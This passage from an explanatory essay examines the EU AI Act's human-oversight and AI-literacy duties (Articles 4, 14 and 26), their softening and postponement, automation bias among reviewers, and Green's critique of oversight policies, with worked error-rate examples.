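|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff | Now |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make effective human oversight possible, and enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

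Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to providing what the subpostmasters lacked, because it requires overseers to have authority as well as knowledge. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an output. Neither article protects them from an employer who counts every override as a delay.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened the literacy duty and postponed the other two. The *EU AI Act* originally required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reason is that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

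Previously, a regulator could ask whether employees knew enough for their work. Now the main question is whether the employer did something to help them learn, and a short online course might be enough. The change is smaller than it may sound, because the old wording was already hedged. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal went further. It would have replaced the employer's duty with a task for governments and the Commission, according to SAIG, a website about complying with the Act.

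The softer duty may weaken protection against automation bias only slightly, since no one knows how much general literacy courses help. It may do more harm by giving employers less reason to find out whether their courses work.

The EU postponed Articles 14 and 26, which would have started to apply to many systems in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For these products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where other safety laws give equivalent protection.

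A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption does not account for drift. A hiring model can become less accurate because applicants have changed, while its design stays the same, and a private employer could keep using it without ever having to meet Article 26.

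### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find little in the Act's drafting history to explain why lawmakers chose to name automation bias, and they see several obstacles to enforcing Article 14.

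Article 14 of the EU AI Act places the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias mainly on the wrong party, the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the consequences of a mistake, which also affect how far people defer to the system. A provider might simply add a notice saying that users may rely on the system too much, and the experiments on general warnings suggest that such a notice would not reliably help.

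Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator cannot observe it directly. A regulator could infer a lack of awareness from a reviewer's mistakes, but one mistake is weak evidence. Suppose that well-supported reviewers catch 70% of a system's errors and badly supported ones catch 40%. A single missed error is then only twice as likely with bad support as with good support (60% versus 30%). Missing 12 errors out of 20 would be about 47 times as likely with bad support, assuming the cases were independent. A regulator therefore needs a series of cases with known correct answers.

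Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who lets the result stand may be deferring to the system or may reasonably think the numbers are too small to show unfairness. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

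For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions in which reviewers worked. An expert could check what reviewers had learned about automation bias, or use time stamps on their decisions to see whether they had time to read each case. Time stamps can show that reviewers worked impossibly fast but not whether they paid attention, so planted errors would provide more direct evidence.

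A provider worried about fines might make reviewers too suspicious, for example by displaying doubts about every output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that reviewers would then reject good outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of mistake because it at least leaves the decision with a person.

The Act also lets providers assess for themselves whether some systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer even to a system meant only to support them. The exemption relies on human review being effective, even though the Act includes Article 14 because it may not be.

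One proposal is to read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, because it requires oversight to be effective. The technical standards that accompany the Act could refer to current research and also cover other biases, such as the tendency to reject good advice. Providers and deployers would then have to update their methods as evidence accumulated. This would require more of them than a notice does, but it depends on research that is often inconclusive. A company could find a study to support almost any popular remedy, including explaining the AI's advice or making reviewers judge a case before they see that advice, so the standards would need to require results from the company's own reviewers.

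EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision where the lender's final decision rested decisively on it, even if an employee had the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. Proving that a decision rested on the score would still be difficult, because an employee who agrees with the score may have reached the same view independently.

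### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people cannot reliably do what such policies require. The policies therefore fail to prevent harm while making the algorithm seem safe enough to use. They also help agencies avoid responsibility by blaming the official who was supposed to catch the error.

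An example shows how this false sense of security could work. Suppose that a benefits agency would accept an error rate of 2% but not 10%. It adopts a system that is wrong in 10% of cases because it assumes that its officials will catch four errors out of five without overturning any correct outputs, which would bring the error rate down to 2%. In fact, like the hypothetical reviewer from earlier, they catch 40% of the errors and overturn 5% of the correct outputs. The final error rate is 10.5% (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05), slightly higher than that of the system without review, which the agency would have rejected.

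Green goes too far in saying that human oversight does not protect against algorithmic harms. If a fault cut the same system's accuracy to 50%, the same officials would raise it to 67.5%. That is protection, though it would still leave almost a third of the decisions wrong. Green's argument is strongest against agencies that rely on human review without measuring it.

His remedy is to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead. The English presumption about computers does roughly the reverse, since courts accept a system's output until the person it harms can raise doubts about it.

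The proposal has drawbacks. Officials also make mistakes and discriminate without AI, as the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. Requiring proof only for the algorithm could preserve a worse human process, so the agency should compare the two. A small council may not be able to afford a trial for each system, though several councils using the same software could share one. A trial before adoption also can't reveal a fault that appears two years later, so someone would have to repeat the test with corrupted outputs while the system was in use.

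There is a good case for keeping the AI Act's duties even if Green is right about how often oversight fails. Institutions appointed human reviewers long before any law required it. If the EU repealed Articles 14 and 26, they would continue to cite those reviewers as a safeguard, but the Act would no longer require them to give reviewers training, authority or support. A reviewer can also cite the duties when a manager refuses them time to check, and the Act's documentation and record-keeping rules create some of the evidence that the subpostmasters could not get.

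A regulator could combine the duties with Green's burden of proof by treating Article 14's requirement of effective oversight as unmet until the provider and deployer show how many planted errors their reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they overturn. The delay until December 2027 gives the bodies drafting the standards time to specify such a test.

It would still cover only AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think that even SCHUFA's scoring system probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, and accounting software with fixed rules, like Horizon, almost certainly does. An organisation that uses such software to accuse people of theft could give its reviewers no training, authority or support without breaching either article.
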